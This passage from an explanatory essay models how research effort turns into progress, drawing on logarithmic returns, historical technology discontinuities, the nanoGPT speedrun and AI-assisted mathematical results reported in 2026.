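Success is often a matter of degree. A vaccine that prevents half of malaria cases is still useful, even if the goal is to prevent them all. The threshold model can handle this by giving each level of success its own difficulty, but forecasters then have to state which level they are forecasting.

Visible progress can narrow the range of difficulties if the remaining work is predictable. Suppose a project consists of 1,000 researcher-years of routine work plus a puzzle that could take between 10 and 10,000. Nobody will finish before 1,010, but there is a two-thirds chance of finishing by 2,000, compared with 10% per doubling of effort for the puzzle alone. Progress on separate parts of a puzzle is harder to interpret. Researchers may quickly solve nine of its ten parts and find that the tenth contains nearly all the difficulty.

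The upper limit is the most arbitrary number in the log-uniform model, although a slow but certain method, such as checking every case, sometimes sets it. Cotton-Barratt argues that errors in the limit have only a modest effect because the model uses its logarithm. In the example, raising the limit from 10,000 to a million researcher-years only halves the chance of success between 100 and 200 researcher-years, from 15% to 7.5%.

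Cotton-Barratt's rough estimate for fusion is also not very sensitive to the assumed difficulty. He assumes spending of $5 billion a year, benefits of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its current level. An extra dollar of research then brings about $22 in expected benefits by making success come slightly earlier. If total spending had to reach 10,000 times its current level for the same 50% chance, the expected benefits would still be $11.

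The limit has a much larger effect on the expected date. Raising it from 10,000 to a million moves the median difficulty from 1,000 to 10,000. If effort grows by 5% a year, the median wait doubles from 47 to 94 years. With a constant team of five, it rises from 180 years to almost 2,000. A funder can therefore often use the model with only a rough idea of the limit, but predicting a date requires a good estimate of it.

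A problem's difficulty can also change while people are working on it. If a new tool makes each researcher-year as productive as ten earlier ones, the next 100 researcher-years in the example have a 52% chance of success instead of 15%. Such tools often come from outside the field, so the problem's own history doesn't help predict them.

Some tools do more than speed up old methods. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859, and on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news reports in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) that Alpöge started with a simpler setting, then moved to another in which two ideas could perhaps be combined, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in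 which computers can check proofs. Williams estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

Earlier mathematicians could not realistically have produced a proof in that form, though a shorter one may exist. Their failures were therefore weak evidence about how much work the problem would take with Claude. When a solution depends on a tool that doesn't exist yet, work done before the tool arrives may not bring the solution closer, and when the problem is solved depends mainly on when somebody builds the tool.

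## When do many separate discoveries add up to a smooth trend?

Work on a single problem brings no visible return until somebody solves it. But a research field contains many problems, and its total output can rise quite smoothly even if nobody can predict when any one of them will be solved. How smooth the trend is depends on how much the problems vary in difficulty and on whether a few discoveries matter far more than the rest.

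### Why a field has logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt assumes that the difficulties of a field's problems are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude. Suppose 30 problems take between 1 and 10 researcher-years each, 30 take between 10 and 100, and 30 take between 100 and 1,000. Solving the first group takes about 120 researcher-years, the second about 1,200 and the third about 12,000. Each tenfold increase in effort therefore brings another 30 solutions.

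To put this in a formula, let c be the number of problems per unit of ln D, where D is difficulty. There are then c dD/D problems with difficulties between D and D + dD, and solving them takes D times as much effort, or c dD. If the easiest problem has a difficulty of 1 and researchers start there, reaching difficulty D takes a total effort of E = c(D − 1) and solves N = c ln D problems. Eliminating D gives

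N = c ln(1 + E/c)

Once E is much larger than c, each doubling of total effort adds about c ln 2 solutions, or nine in this example. The field actually gets these logarithmic returns. For a single problem of unknown difficulty, logarithmic returns were only an average over the outcomes a forecaster thought possible.

The argument also assumes that a problem's benefit is unrelated to its difficulty. Cotton-Barratt accepts that the simplest breakthroughs are sometimes the most valuable, which would change the result considerably. If the problems in each tenfold range of difficulty were worth half as much as those in the previous range, the total benefit could never exceed twice that of the first range. If they were worth twice as much, returns would diminish more slowly than logarithmically.

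### Does the order of work matter?

Researchers who knew every problem's benefit and difficulty would start with the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of effort. If they knew only the difficulties, they would start with the easiest problems. If they knew neither, they might divide their effort equally among all the problems. Real researchers have only partial knowledge of benefits and difficulties.

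Cotton-Barratt compares these policies in a field of 100 equally valuable problems. The first problem takes one unit of effort and each one after that takes 5% more than the one before, so the hardest takes 125. All 100 together take about 2,610 units. (Cotton-Barratt's figure of 2,484 leaves out the last problem.) Because the benefits are equal, starting with the problems that give the most benefit per unit of effort means starting with the easiest.

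| Total effort | Solved, easiest or best value first | Solved, all in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 1 |
| 200 | 49 | 16 |
| 400 | 62 | 33 |
| 800 | 76 | 51 |
| 1,600 | 90 | 73 |

When researchers start with the easiest problems, each doubling of effort in the table brings 13 or 14 solutions, close to the 14.2 that the formula predicts. When they work on all the problems at once, they solve nothing until each problem has received a full unit of effort. After that, each doubling brings somewhat more solutions than the last, because they divide their effort among fewer remaining problems. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the number of solutions per unit of effort falls by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would halve it. With 200 problems instead of 100, the factor is 1.9.

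Cotton-Barratt doubts that this concentration of effort is common, because work in a field usually raises more questions than it answers. The classification of finite simple groups, a mathematical project with a definite end, may be an exception.

If benefits differ, the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of effort are not always the easiest, but returns are still logarithmic over a middle range. Suppose half the problems are worth ten times as much as the others. Researchers will accept ten times the difficulty for a valuable problem. Once they are working on both kinds, each time they halve the benefit they require per unit of effort, total effort doubles and they add as many problems of each kind as they did with the previous halving.

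### The start and end of a field

The logarithmic rule fails early on, when each problem is hardly more difficult than the last. In the easiest-first example, 5 units of effort are enough to solve 4 problems, 10 units to solve 8, 20 to solve 14 and 40 to solve 22. The first doubling of effort doubles the output, and the third still multiplies it by about 1.6.

Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that fits this pattern. Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors, and found a square-root relationship in young fields and a logarithmic one in mature fields. Under a square-root law, doubling the effort multiplies output by about 1.4, which is close to the increase in the example during the shift from the early pattern to the later one. But the number of first-rate contributors is a rough measure of progress.

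Eventually a field runs out of problems. In the example, only ten problems remain after 1,600 units of effort, so no amount of further work can solve the usual 14. A reader could not predict this from the four doublings in the table.

### From discoveries to exponential growth

In *Scientific Progress* (1978), Rescher had already inferred logarithmic returns from the steady flow of first-rate discoveries, since the resources behind it were growing quickly. In the United States, research spending rose by about 10% a year after the Second World War, doubling about every seven years. Rescher attributed the logarithmic returns to the limits of scientific instruments, an explanation Cotton-Barratt considers relevant only to some fields.

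This evidence is weak because it relies on historians to judge which discoveries are "first-rate". If they tend to pick about the same number from every decade, they will find a straight line however fast science is progressing. Drug approvals avoid this problem, because a regulator decides what counts. However, Cotton-Barratt notes that researchers have proposed several reasons why approvals haven't kept pace with budgets, and it isn't clear that a shortage of easy discoveries explains the whole gap. Stricter safety requirements, for instance, would also make each drug more expensive. Cotton-Barratt did derive the law from theory before learning of Rescher's work, so the theory wasn't built to fit Rescher's data.

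The law can turn a rough trend into an estimate of what extra funding would achieve. In Cotton-Barratt's example, investment in medical research grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months per decade. Each 3% increase in total resources then adds 0.6 months of healthy life, and a doubling adds about 14 months.

The same law can produce exponential growth in performance. If total effort grows exponentially at a rate g, then ln E rises by g each year. Outside the early and late stages of a field, the number of discoveries is therefore

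N(t) = N(0) + c g t

which is a steady flow. If each discovery multiplies performance by 1 + m, then

A(t) = A₀ (1 + m)^(cgt)

and performance grows exponentially. In the field of 100 problems, c is 1/ln 1.05, or 20.5. If total effort grows by 7% a year, researchers make about 1.4 discoveries a year. If each one improves performance by 5%, performance also grows by 7% a year.

Leaving time out of the equations shows how this relates to the return to research. If each discovery takes a fraction s more effort than the one before, performance is proportional to total effort raised to the power

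r = ln(1 + m) / ln(1 + s)

This power is the return to research. Bloom and colleagues estimate a return of one third for the US economy, which would mean that each 1% gain makes the next 1% gain about 3% harder. For chips they estimate a return of 5, which would mean that each 1% gain makes the next only 0.2% harder. Wright's law also follows if the effort put into improving a product is proportional to the amount produced.

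Whether the effects of discoveries multiply is a separate question from how often discoveries arrive. Slate Star Codex reports an argument from Michael Webb, one of Bloom's co-authors, that a new material allowing 5% more transistors on a chip has the same percentage effect whether the chip previously held a hundred transistors or a million.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how improvements to language models combine in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They changed one part of a small model at a time and measured how much computing it needed to reach the same performance. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement over an older type of model, but the changes together brought only a 7.9-fold improvement. On a logarithmic scale, that is two thirds of the predicted gain. If combined gains kept falling one third short on that scale, growth would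 still be exponential, but slower than the separate gains suggest.

### How often does progress jump?

The derivation describes averages over many discoveries. To find out how far real trends depart from such averages, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) searched the history of technology for abrupt advances. For each new data point, it extrapolated the earlier trend and measured how many years early the advance had come. For example, if a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and then jumps from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. The investigation called a discontinuity "large" if it exceeded 100 years and "robust" if the researchers judged it a clear break from the earlier trend.

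A study of 38 trends in about 21 areas found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14, some by affecting more than one trend. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust discontinuity.

These figures overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. It calls its results a loose upper bound. Even in this sample, large, robust discontinuities accounted for only 14% of the progress in an average trend. The ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 had no discontinuity equal to ten or more years of progress, and neither did the energy of particle accelerators.

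Jumps were most common in measures of a single feature of a product. Of 16 such trends, including ship size and building height, 13 had a jump equal to at least ten years' progress. Of the six trends that measured how well a product did its job, such as the effectiveness of syphilis treatment, only two had such a jump, and neither was large. One reason may be that a builder can decide to make something much bigger. The Eiffel Tower was roughly 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, but it did not depend on a comparable scientific discovery. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

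The size of a jump also depends on the curve used for the earlier trend. The Royal Navy's largest ships show 17 discontinuities across two measures of size if the trend is linear or exponential, and none if it is hyperbolic. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, adds that hindsight can show which curve was right when people at the time couldn't have known. When aircraft arrived, the speed of Atlantic steamships could have been growing linearly or exponentially. Later voyages showed that the growth was linear, which makes the first transatlantic flight look about 500 years early. A forecaster who had assumed exponential growth would have been wrong by much less.

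A large measured jump may not be very surprising. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, worked very badly, and the second, in 1866, was over 1,300 years ahead of the trend in message speed. But the second cable performed about as well as good cables elsewhere, so Korzekwa thinks forecasters would have asked how soon somebody could lay a normal cable across the Atlantic. Extrapolating from past message speeds would have helped them little.

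Some jumps also changed the trend that followed. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 it jumped by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at that rate, and afterward it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. A forecast that included the jump but kept the old rate would have been much too low.

### How a single invention can produce a smooth trend

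Steady growth doesn't always come from a steady flow of discoveries. By one earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain this gain with experiments on small models, but the changes they tested brought less than a tenfold gain together. They then measured how the gains varied with scale.

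Gundlach and colleagues found that most gains were about the same at every scale they tested. The main exception was the switch from LSTMs, which process text one word after another, to Transformers. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing used. At a small training scale, an LSTM needed about eight times as much computing as a Transformer to reach the same quality, and at a larger scale it needed 29 times as much. A second exception was Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more training data. The researchers calculated its effect from published formulas.

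At 2023 computing budgets, the extrapolated gain was 352-fold from the Transformer and 3.7-fold from the new scaling rule. The total gain from everything that could be accounted for was 3,360-fold, so these two supplied 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

A smooth exponential trend can occur with hardly any new discoveries if an invention's advantage grows with computing. The computing used for notable models grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, if an invention's advantage slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in computing, its measured benefit grows by about 63% a year with no further inventions. Gundlach and colleagues calculate this growth rate for a series of ever larger modern Transformers compared with LSTMs. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the same series has a constant twofold advantage, so its growth rate is zero. If developers stopped increasing the computing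 they use, the growth relative to LSTMs would stop too.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated far beyond their largest models, which had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). The exact gains therefore depend heavily on how LSTMs would have performed at sizes nobody trained. But the two innovations still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the measured difference in scaling by 25% either way. Their estimate of the total gain also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Even if small innovations supplied all the missing gain, the two large ones would still account for 72% of the full gain on a logarithmic scale.

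### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun has an unusually complete public log of small advances. Contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The contest's repository, *Modded-NanoGPT*, lists what changed with each record.

In April 2026, METR (2026) analysed the first 77 records, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. The average record reduced the time by about 4.4%, but the average hides a large difference between early and late records. Five early steps account for nearly half of the speedup on a logarithmic scale:

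| Main change | Training time | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned settings and a better way to encode word positions | 45 to 31.4 minutes | 30% |
| Muon, a new method of adjusting the model's parameters | 31.4 to 24.9 minutes | 21% |
| A package of known techniques | 22.3 to 15.2 minutes | 32% |
| New connections between layers, with other changes | 10.8 to 8.2 minutes | 24% |
| FlexAttention, a new software tool | 7.2 to 5.03 minutes | 30% |

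The largest steps rarely came from the most fundamental ideas. METR classed Muon as a breakthrough, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. But *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes the two biggest steps after the first, the package of known techniques and FlexAttention, as imports from other projects. METR found that only one of the first 20 records used an idea invented for the contest, compared with a third of the later ones.

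The speedrun, a contest to imitate GPT-2, produced a 31-fold speedup in 22 months, or more than sixfold a year. Much of the early progress came from adopting research that other people had already done, so this rate overstates the pace of discovery. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* instead counts from GPT-2's release in 2019 and finds that efficiency rose about 1.6-fold a year.

After the 19th record, in January 2025, the steps became small and regular. METR (2026) reported that no record from then until April 2026 cut the training time by more than 8%. Using interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates from the code, METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, with no clear upward trend as the training time halved. In a typical step from this period, described in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), three students cut the record by 0.6 seconds,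 to 81.2 seconds, after dozens of failed experiments.

Constant effort per 1% improvement can be consistent with logarithmic returns if total effort includes the earlier research that contributors drew on. Under logarithmic returns, the effort per 1% should rise in proportion to total effort. METR estimates that contributors' total hours rose about fivefold over this period, so counting only those hours, the effort per 1% should have risen about fivefold too. If the earlier research also counts, the contest added only a small percentage to total effort, and the effort per 1% would hardly have changed. METR expects the effort per 1% to rise over a wider range, and its figures for working time are rough.

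Progress was also less regular when measured by calendar date than by hours of work. The repository lists no new record between late January and late May 2025. The record time stayed near three minutes until July, then fell by a fifth by October, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. In June, someone forecasting from calendar dates would probably have concluded that the contest was nearly over.

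Then, in October 2026, a single idea cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes the method, which gives the model retrieved hints based on n-grams, or short runs of consecutive words or parts of words. This sixfold speedup was larger than all the improvements since the start of 2025 combined. At METR's rate of 16 hours per 1%, it would have taken about 2,800 hours of work, more than the 1,650 hours METR estimated for all work on the contest up to April 2026. Nothing in the earlier steady progress indicated that such a large speedup was possible.

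The speedrun fixes the size of the model, so it is also a poor place to look for inventions like the Transformer. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, written before Brunborg's record, found no speedrun innovation whose benefit clearly grew with scale.

### When a heavy tail destroys smoothness

Random differences between discoveries matter less as their number grows, provided that very large ones are rare enough. If n independent discoveries each bring an average benefit μ with standard deviation σ, their total has a mean of nμ and a standard deviation of σ√n. The typical fluctuation as a share of the total is therefore

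σ / (μ√n)

If σ equals μ, the total from 100 discoveries typically varies by 10%, and the total from 10,000 by 1%.

Heavy tails weaken this averaging. Suppose 1,000 discoveries have benefits that follow a Pareto distribution. With an exponent of 3, the largest discovery typically supplies less than 1% of the total benefit. With an exponent of 1.5, it supplies about 3%, and the fluctuations shrink more slowly than the formula implies because the standard deviation is infinite. Below an exponent of 1, adding more discoveries never produces a smooth trend. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, the largest discovery supplies roughly half of the total, however many discoveries there are.

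The condition is easier to meet if discoveries multiply performance, since the gains then add up on a logarithmic scale. If a discovery multiplies performance by more than y with probability y^(−k), it adds more than z to the logarithm with probability e^(−kz). The logarithmic gains therefore have a thin tail, even though the multiples have a heavy one. This is why Kortum's model with a Pareto tail produces a fairly smooth exponential trend after enough records.

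Brunborg's record doesn't fit that pattern. The average step among the first 19 speedrun records, when steps were largest, corresponds to a k of about 6.8. With that k, the chance that any one record would bring a sixfold speedup is about 1 in 170,000. Either the logarithms of the gains also have a heavy tail, or hints from n-grams made possible a group of improvements that earlier records had not used. Either way, the small steps after January 2025 were a poor predictor of the largest later step.

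A jump in one technology may be invisible in a broader trend. If an index averages the logarithms of 100 equally important technologies, a sixfold improvement in one of them raises the index by only 1.8%. Cunningham and Shetty expect each new generation of AI agents to bring a burst of easy improvements to AI research and then run out of them, but they think overall progress will look smooth because new models arrive often and human discoveries keep creating more improvements for the agents to find. Averaging smooths the trend only if the jumps come at different times. It does little to smooth the effect of an invention such as the Transformer, which changed many areas of AI at once, although in that case the gradual growth of computing spread the gain over several years.

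Cotton-Barratt leaves out fields in which one discovery is much larger than the next biggest, because returns in those fields would change abruptly when that discovery was made. He recommends treating the large discovery as a single problem of unknown difficulty, or perhaps combining that model with logarithmic returns for the rest of the field.

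## What do open problems in mathematics show about difficulty?

Conjectures are well suited to testing these models because we usually know when they were stated and, if they have been settled, when that happened. Mathematicians also keep public lists of unsolved problems, so the record includes failures that would be missing from most histories of technology.

### From conjecture to proof

The time between a conjecture and its proof varies widely. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960. The Adams conjecture took eight years to prove, from 1963 to 1971, while the Heawood conjecture took 78, from 1890 to 1968.

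In 2010, Arbesman and Courtland used the time it took to solve 18 problems to forecast when P versus NP would be solved. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. They estimated about a 50% chance that it would be solved by 2024. Critics objected that a sample of only solved problems underestimates how long problems take to solve.

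Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, therefore included both kinds. They started from Wikipedia's list of conjectures and found usable dates for 144, of which mathematicians had settled 60 by January 2012. The simplest distribution that fitted was an exponential one, in which the chance that a conjecture is still open after t years is

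e^(−0.01t)

Each open conjecture then has about a 1% chance of being solved each year, no matter how long it has been open, so the average wait is 100 years.

The average wait would seem much shorter if we counted only solved conjectures. The number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, so most are recent, and the recent ones that take long to solve are still open. With these two rates, the average wait among solved conjectures would be only 1/(0.01 + 0.02), or 33 years.

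The 1% figure is rough. Quickly solved conjectures rarely become famous enough to enter such a list, so the sample probably contains too few short waits. The sample is also too small to determine how the waits are distributed. Hisano and Sornette found that three other distributions, one with a heavy tail, fitted about as well.

The paper gave P versus NP a 41% chance of being solved by 2024. This equals 1 − e^(−0.53), the chance of a solution within 53 years of 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But by 2012, 41 of those years had passed without a solution. In an exponential distribution, the years already passed don't affect the chance of a solution in later years, so the chance for the remaining 12 years was only about 11%.

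### A constant rate with more mathematicians

If every year of a mathematician's work had the same chance of solving a given problem, the yearly rate of solutions would rise with the number of mathematicians. Hisano and Sornette estimated the growth in that number from world population, which grew by nearly 2% a year. At 2%, total effort doubles every 35 years. If the solution rate instead stays constant at 1% a year, an open problem has a 30% chance of being solved during one doubling and the same chance during the next, which takes twice as much work. Difficulty then follows a Pareto distribution with an α of 0.01/0.02, or 0.5, and the returns to work on a single problem are roughly logarithmic.

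The data are compatible with this pattern but don't establish it. Hisano and Sornette also found that the number of solutions grew by about 3.5% a year, faster than the number of conjectures, which suggests that the yearly rate of solution was rising and returns were better than logarithmic. But the number of mathematicians has probably grown faster than the world's population. If their total effort grew by 4% a year, a 1% yearly rate of solution would mean only a 16% chance per doubling of effort.

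### The results of 2026

Research effort in mathematics grew gradually for more than a century, but in 2026 a new kind of effort arrived within months. Its early targets were the problems that Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, had posed across more than a thousand papers. Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023.

AI tools helped mark about 100 Erdős problems as solved after October 2025, but this early progress came mostly from finding published solutions rather than discovering new ones, according to Scientific American. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, for which nobody could find an earlier solution, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. That month, the mathematician Terence Tao estimated that only 1% to 2% of open problems were simple enough for AI tools to solve with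 little human help, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*.

In remarks that Cunningham and Shetty quote, Tao counted "fifty-odd" Erdős problems solved with AI assistance by early April and about six hundred left. He compared the tools to machines that can jump two metres and have been set loose in a mountain range. They had cleared the lowest walls, and better models might clear a few more.

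Much larger results followed. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the 1939 Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture gives a simple test for whether one set of polynomial formulas can be undone by another. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that on 1 August OpenAI announced solutions, with computer-checkable proofs, to ten problems that had each been open for at least a decade. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

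On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on the centre line of a strip. One of the papers proved a weaker result, that none lie in the outer quarter of the strip. None of the results settled a Millennium Prize Problem, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

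The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted on 26 October, The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions on n variables can all hold at once, and trying every combination takes 2^n steps. OpenAI's model found an algorithm that avoids exponential growth. Anthropic also posted a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

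The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came on 20 November, and MoveTheNeedle.news reports that two organisations behind the Lean proof language endorsed it the next day. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that a matrix's permanent, unlike its determinant, takes more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications to compute, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*.

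### Did progress stop after the easy problems?

AI solved harder problems as well as easy ones. The share of problems it solved rose during the year, even though later attempts included much harder ones.

| Date in 2026 | Problems | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Erdős problems in a database of AI attempts | | 1–2% |
| May | 353 Erdős problems tried by Google DeepMind | 9 | 2.5% |
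| 1 September | 68 hard Erdős problems, one attempt each by GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 3% |
| 6 October | About 4,000 problems tried by OpenAI | About 234 in full | 6% |
| 29 October | The same 68 hard problems, all solvers | 17 | 25% |

The first figure comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, which also reports Tao's warning that people rarely publish failures. The rows cover different problems and budgets, so they aren't directly comparable. The 68 hard problems allow a better comparison. Bloom chose them as the most difficult and interesting Erdős problems still open in August, and estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of that standard.

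Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets. Across all its attempts, Astra solved one of the two problems six times out of six and the other four times out of four, so its advantage over the other models on these problems was not just luck.

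Astra solved three more problems in some attempts but not others. Most of the remaining problems got between two and five attempts each, 172 in total, and all of them failed. Running the same model again therefore brought a few more solutions and then almost none, as Tao's picture of the jumping machines would predict. But the next advance came within weeks, and by 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them through OpenAI's October release.

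At Hisano and Sornette's rate of 1% a year, a list of 68 problems would yield about 0.17 solutions in three months. The actual number was about a hundred times that. Solving a quarter of the list at the old rate would have taken 29 years. If AI had only added more effort of the old kind, it would have had to supply 78% as much effort as all earlier mathematicians combined, assuming an α of 0.5. More plausibly, AI made some problems much easier and left others nearly as hard as before, which would also explain Astra's mixture of reliable successes and repeated failures.

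The costs of solving these problems support Cotton-Barratt's assumption that difficulties spread over several orders of magnitude. Astra's successful attempts at the hard Erdős problems cost between $47 and $1,384 each. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that a typical October result cost between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). These figures leave out failed attempts. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 to get solutions to five problems, or about $44,000 each.

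The number of open problems also depends on how quickly people add new ones. Bloom's list grew from nearly 1,000 problems in August 2025 to 1,217 a year later. On 1 September 2026, 652 were still open, slightly more than Tao's rough count in the spring.

### Difficulty for people and for machines

The number of years a problem has been open is a poor measure of its difficulty, because it also depends on how many people have tried to solve it. Many Erdős problems attracted little attention before AI companies took an interest. Some had already been solved. In December 2025, Barreto posted a solution to problem 333 and learned within hours that Erdős had published one in 1977.

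Famous problems are a better test, because many mathematicians had tried them. Their difficulty for people did not reliably predict which ones AI would solve first. The Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, was solved before VP ≠ VNP, which had been open for fewer than 50. OpenAI's October papers included results on 90 (18%) of the 500 problems that an AI-made ranking placed highest in mathematics, whereas only about 9% of the problems OpenAI tried produced any result. However, the ranking measures importance more than difficulty, and OpenAI may have tried only some of the 500.

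Experts were also wrong about which results would be proved together. The number theorist Frank Calegari said that nobody had imagined anyone would prove OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis without also proving the full hypothesis. A different company proved the full hypothesis six weeks later.

Some problems may have been hard for people because they were looking for the wrong answer. Mathematicians generally believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture, so they had little reason to search for the counterexample that OpenAI's model found with tools from a distant branch of mathematics. But counterexamples made up only 21% of the October results, so looking for the wrong answer can't explain most of them. Counterexamples also aren't necessarily easy to find. Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify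 but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

Machines can also use proofs that no person could write or read. The mathematician behind the Riemann proof gave up translating its Lean code into ordinary prose after more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

Some problems that are hard for people are still hard for AI. In its first attempts, Astra solved only 2 of the 68 problems Bloom considered hardest. AI has done best in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, according to Quanta Magazine, so its record on Erdős problems is weaker evidence about fields such as geometry.

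### How close is P versus NP?

Aaronson and Fortnow both believe that P ≠ NP, and both followed the autumn's results closely. Aaronson wrote in a blog post of 25 November that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* in December that he saw no good approach, and he repeated an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

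The two big results in complexity theory don't settle the disagreement. The proof of VP ≠ VNP shows that AI can prove a computation hard, which is the kind of proof P ≠ NP needs. But it covers only computations made of additions and multiplications, and ordinary computers can use other methods. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed that a problem was easier than many researchers had assumed, by giving a faster algorithm for it, though that algorithm isn't known to be close to the polynomial speed that would make P equal to NP.

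Past rates of success are no more helpful. If P versus NP has a 1% chance of being solved each year, it has about a 10% chance of being solved in the next decade. If it has the same chance as one of the 68 Erdős problems, 25% every three months, it has a 68% chance of being solved within a year. That estimate is probably too high, because the easiest of the 68 were presumably solved first. But nobody knows which group of problems P versus NP belongs to, and a forecaster who asked only Aaronson or only Fortnow would be far too certain.

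### Why technology may be different

OpenAI calls mathematics a particularly clear test of reasoning, because its problems are precise and people can check proposed proofs. But only 42% of the October results came with complete proofs in Lean, which a computer can check automatically. Within four days of the release, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 had needed repairs.

Mathematics also needs no physical experiments. The average October result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most of the results came from [one prompt to a single AI agent](Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

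A drug has to go through years of trials, however quickly somebody thinks of it, and engineers have to build a reactor before they can learn whether it is economical. Cunningham and Shetty point out that even in AI research, progress depends on scarce computing for experiments as well as on thinking. Mathematics is closer to programming than to medicine or energy, because in both a computer can test many answers with little effort.

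A proof also counts as a solution no matter how long or ugly it is. Some mathematicians object that this puts results ahead of understanding, and they would say an unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis leaves much of the work undone. Technology usually has to meet a stricter standard, since a reactor that works once at enormous cost doesn't solve the problem of cheap energy.

Finally, mathematicians had written down thousands of precise questions before AI could answer any of them, so OpenAI could try 4,000 problems and publish the few hundred successes. Engineers have no comparable list of possible inventions, and for many technologies, deciding exactly what to build is a large part of the difficulty.

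## Can a ceiling be seen before progress reaches it?

Technologies don't come with a list of the problems left to solve, so forecasters often look for signs of a limit in the record of past progress. They usually fit a logistic curve to that record and read off the curve's ceiling.

### How late the curve bends

The logistic curve is the solution of

dD/dt = r D (1 − D/K)

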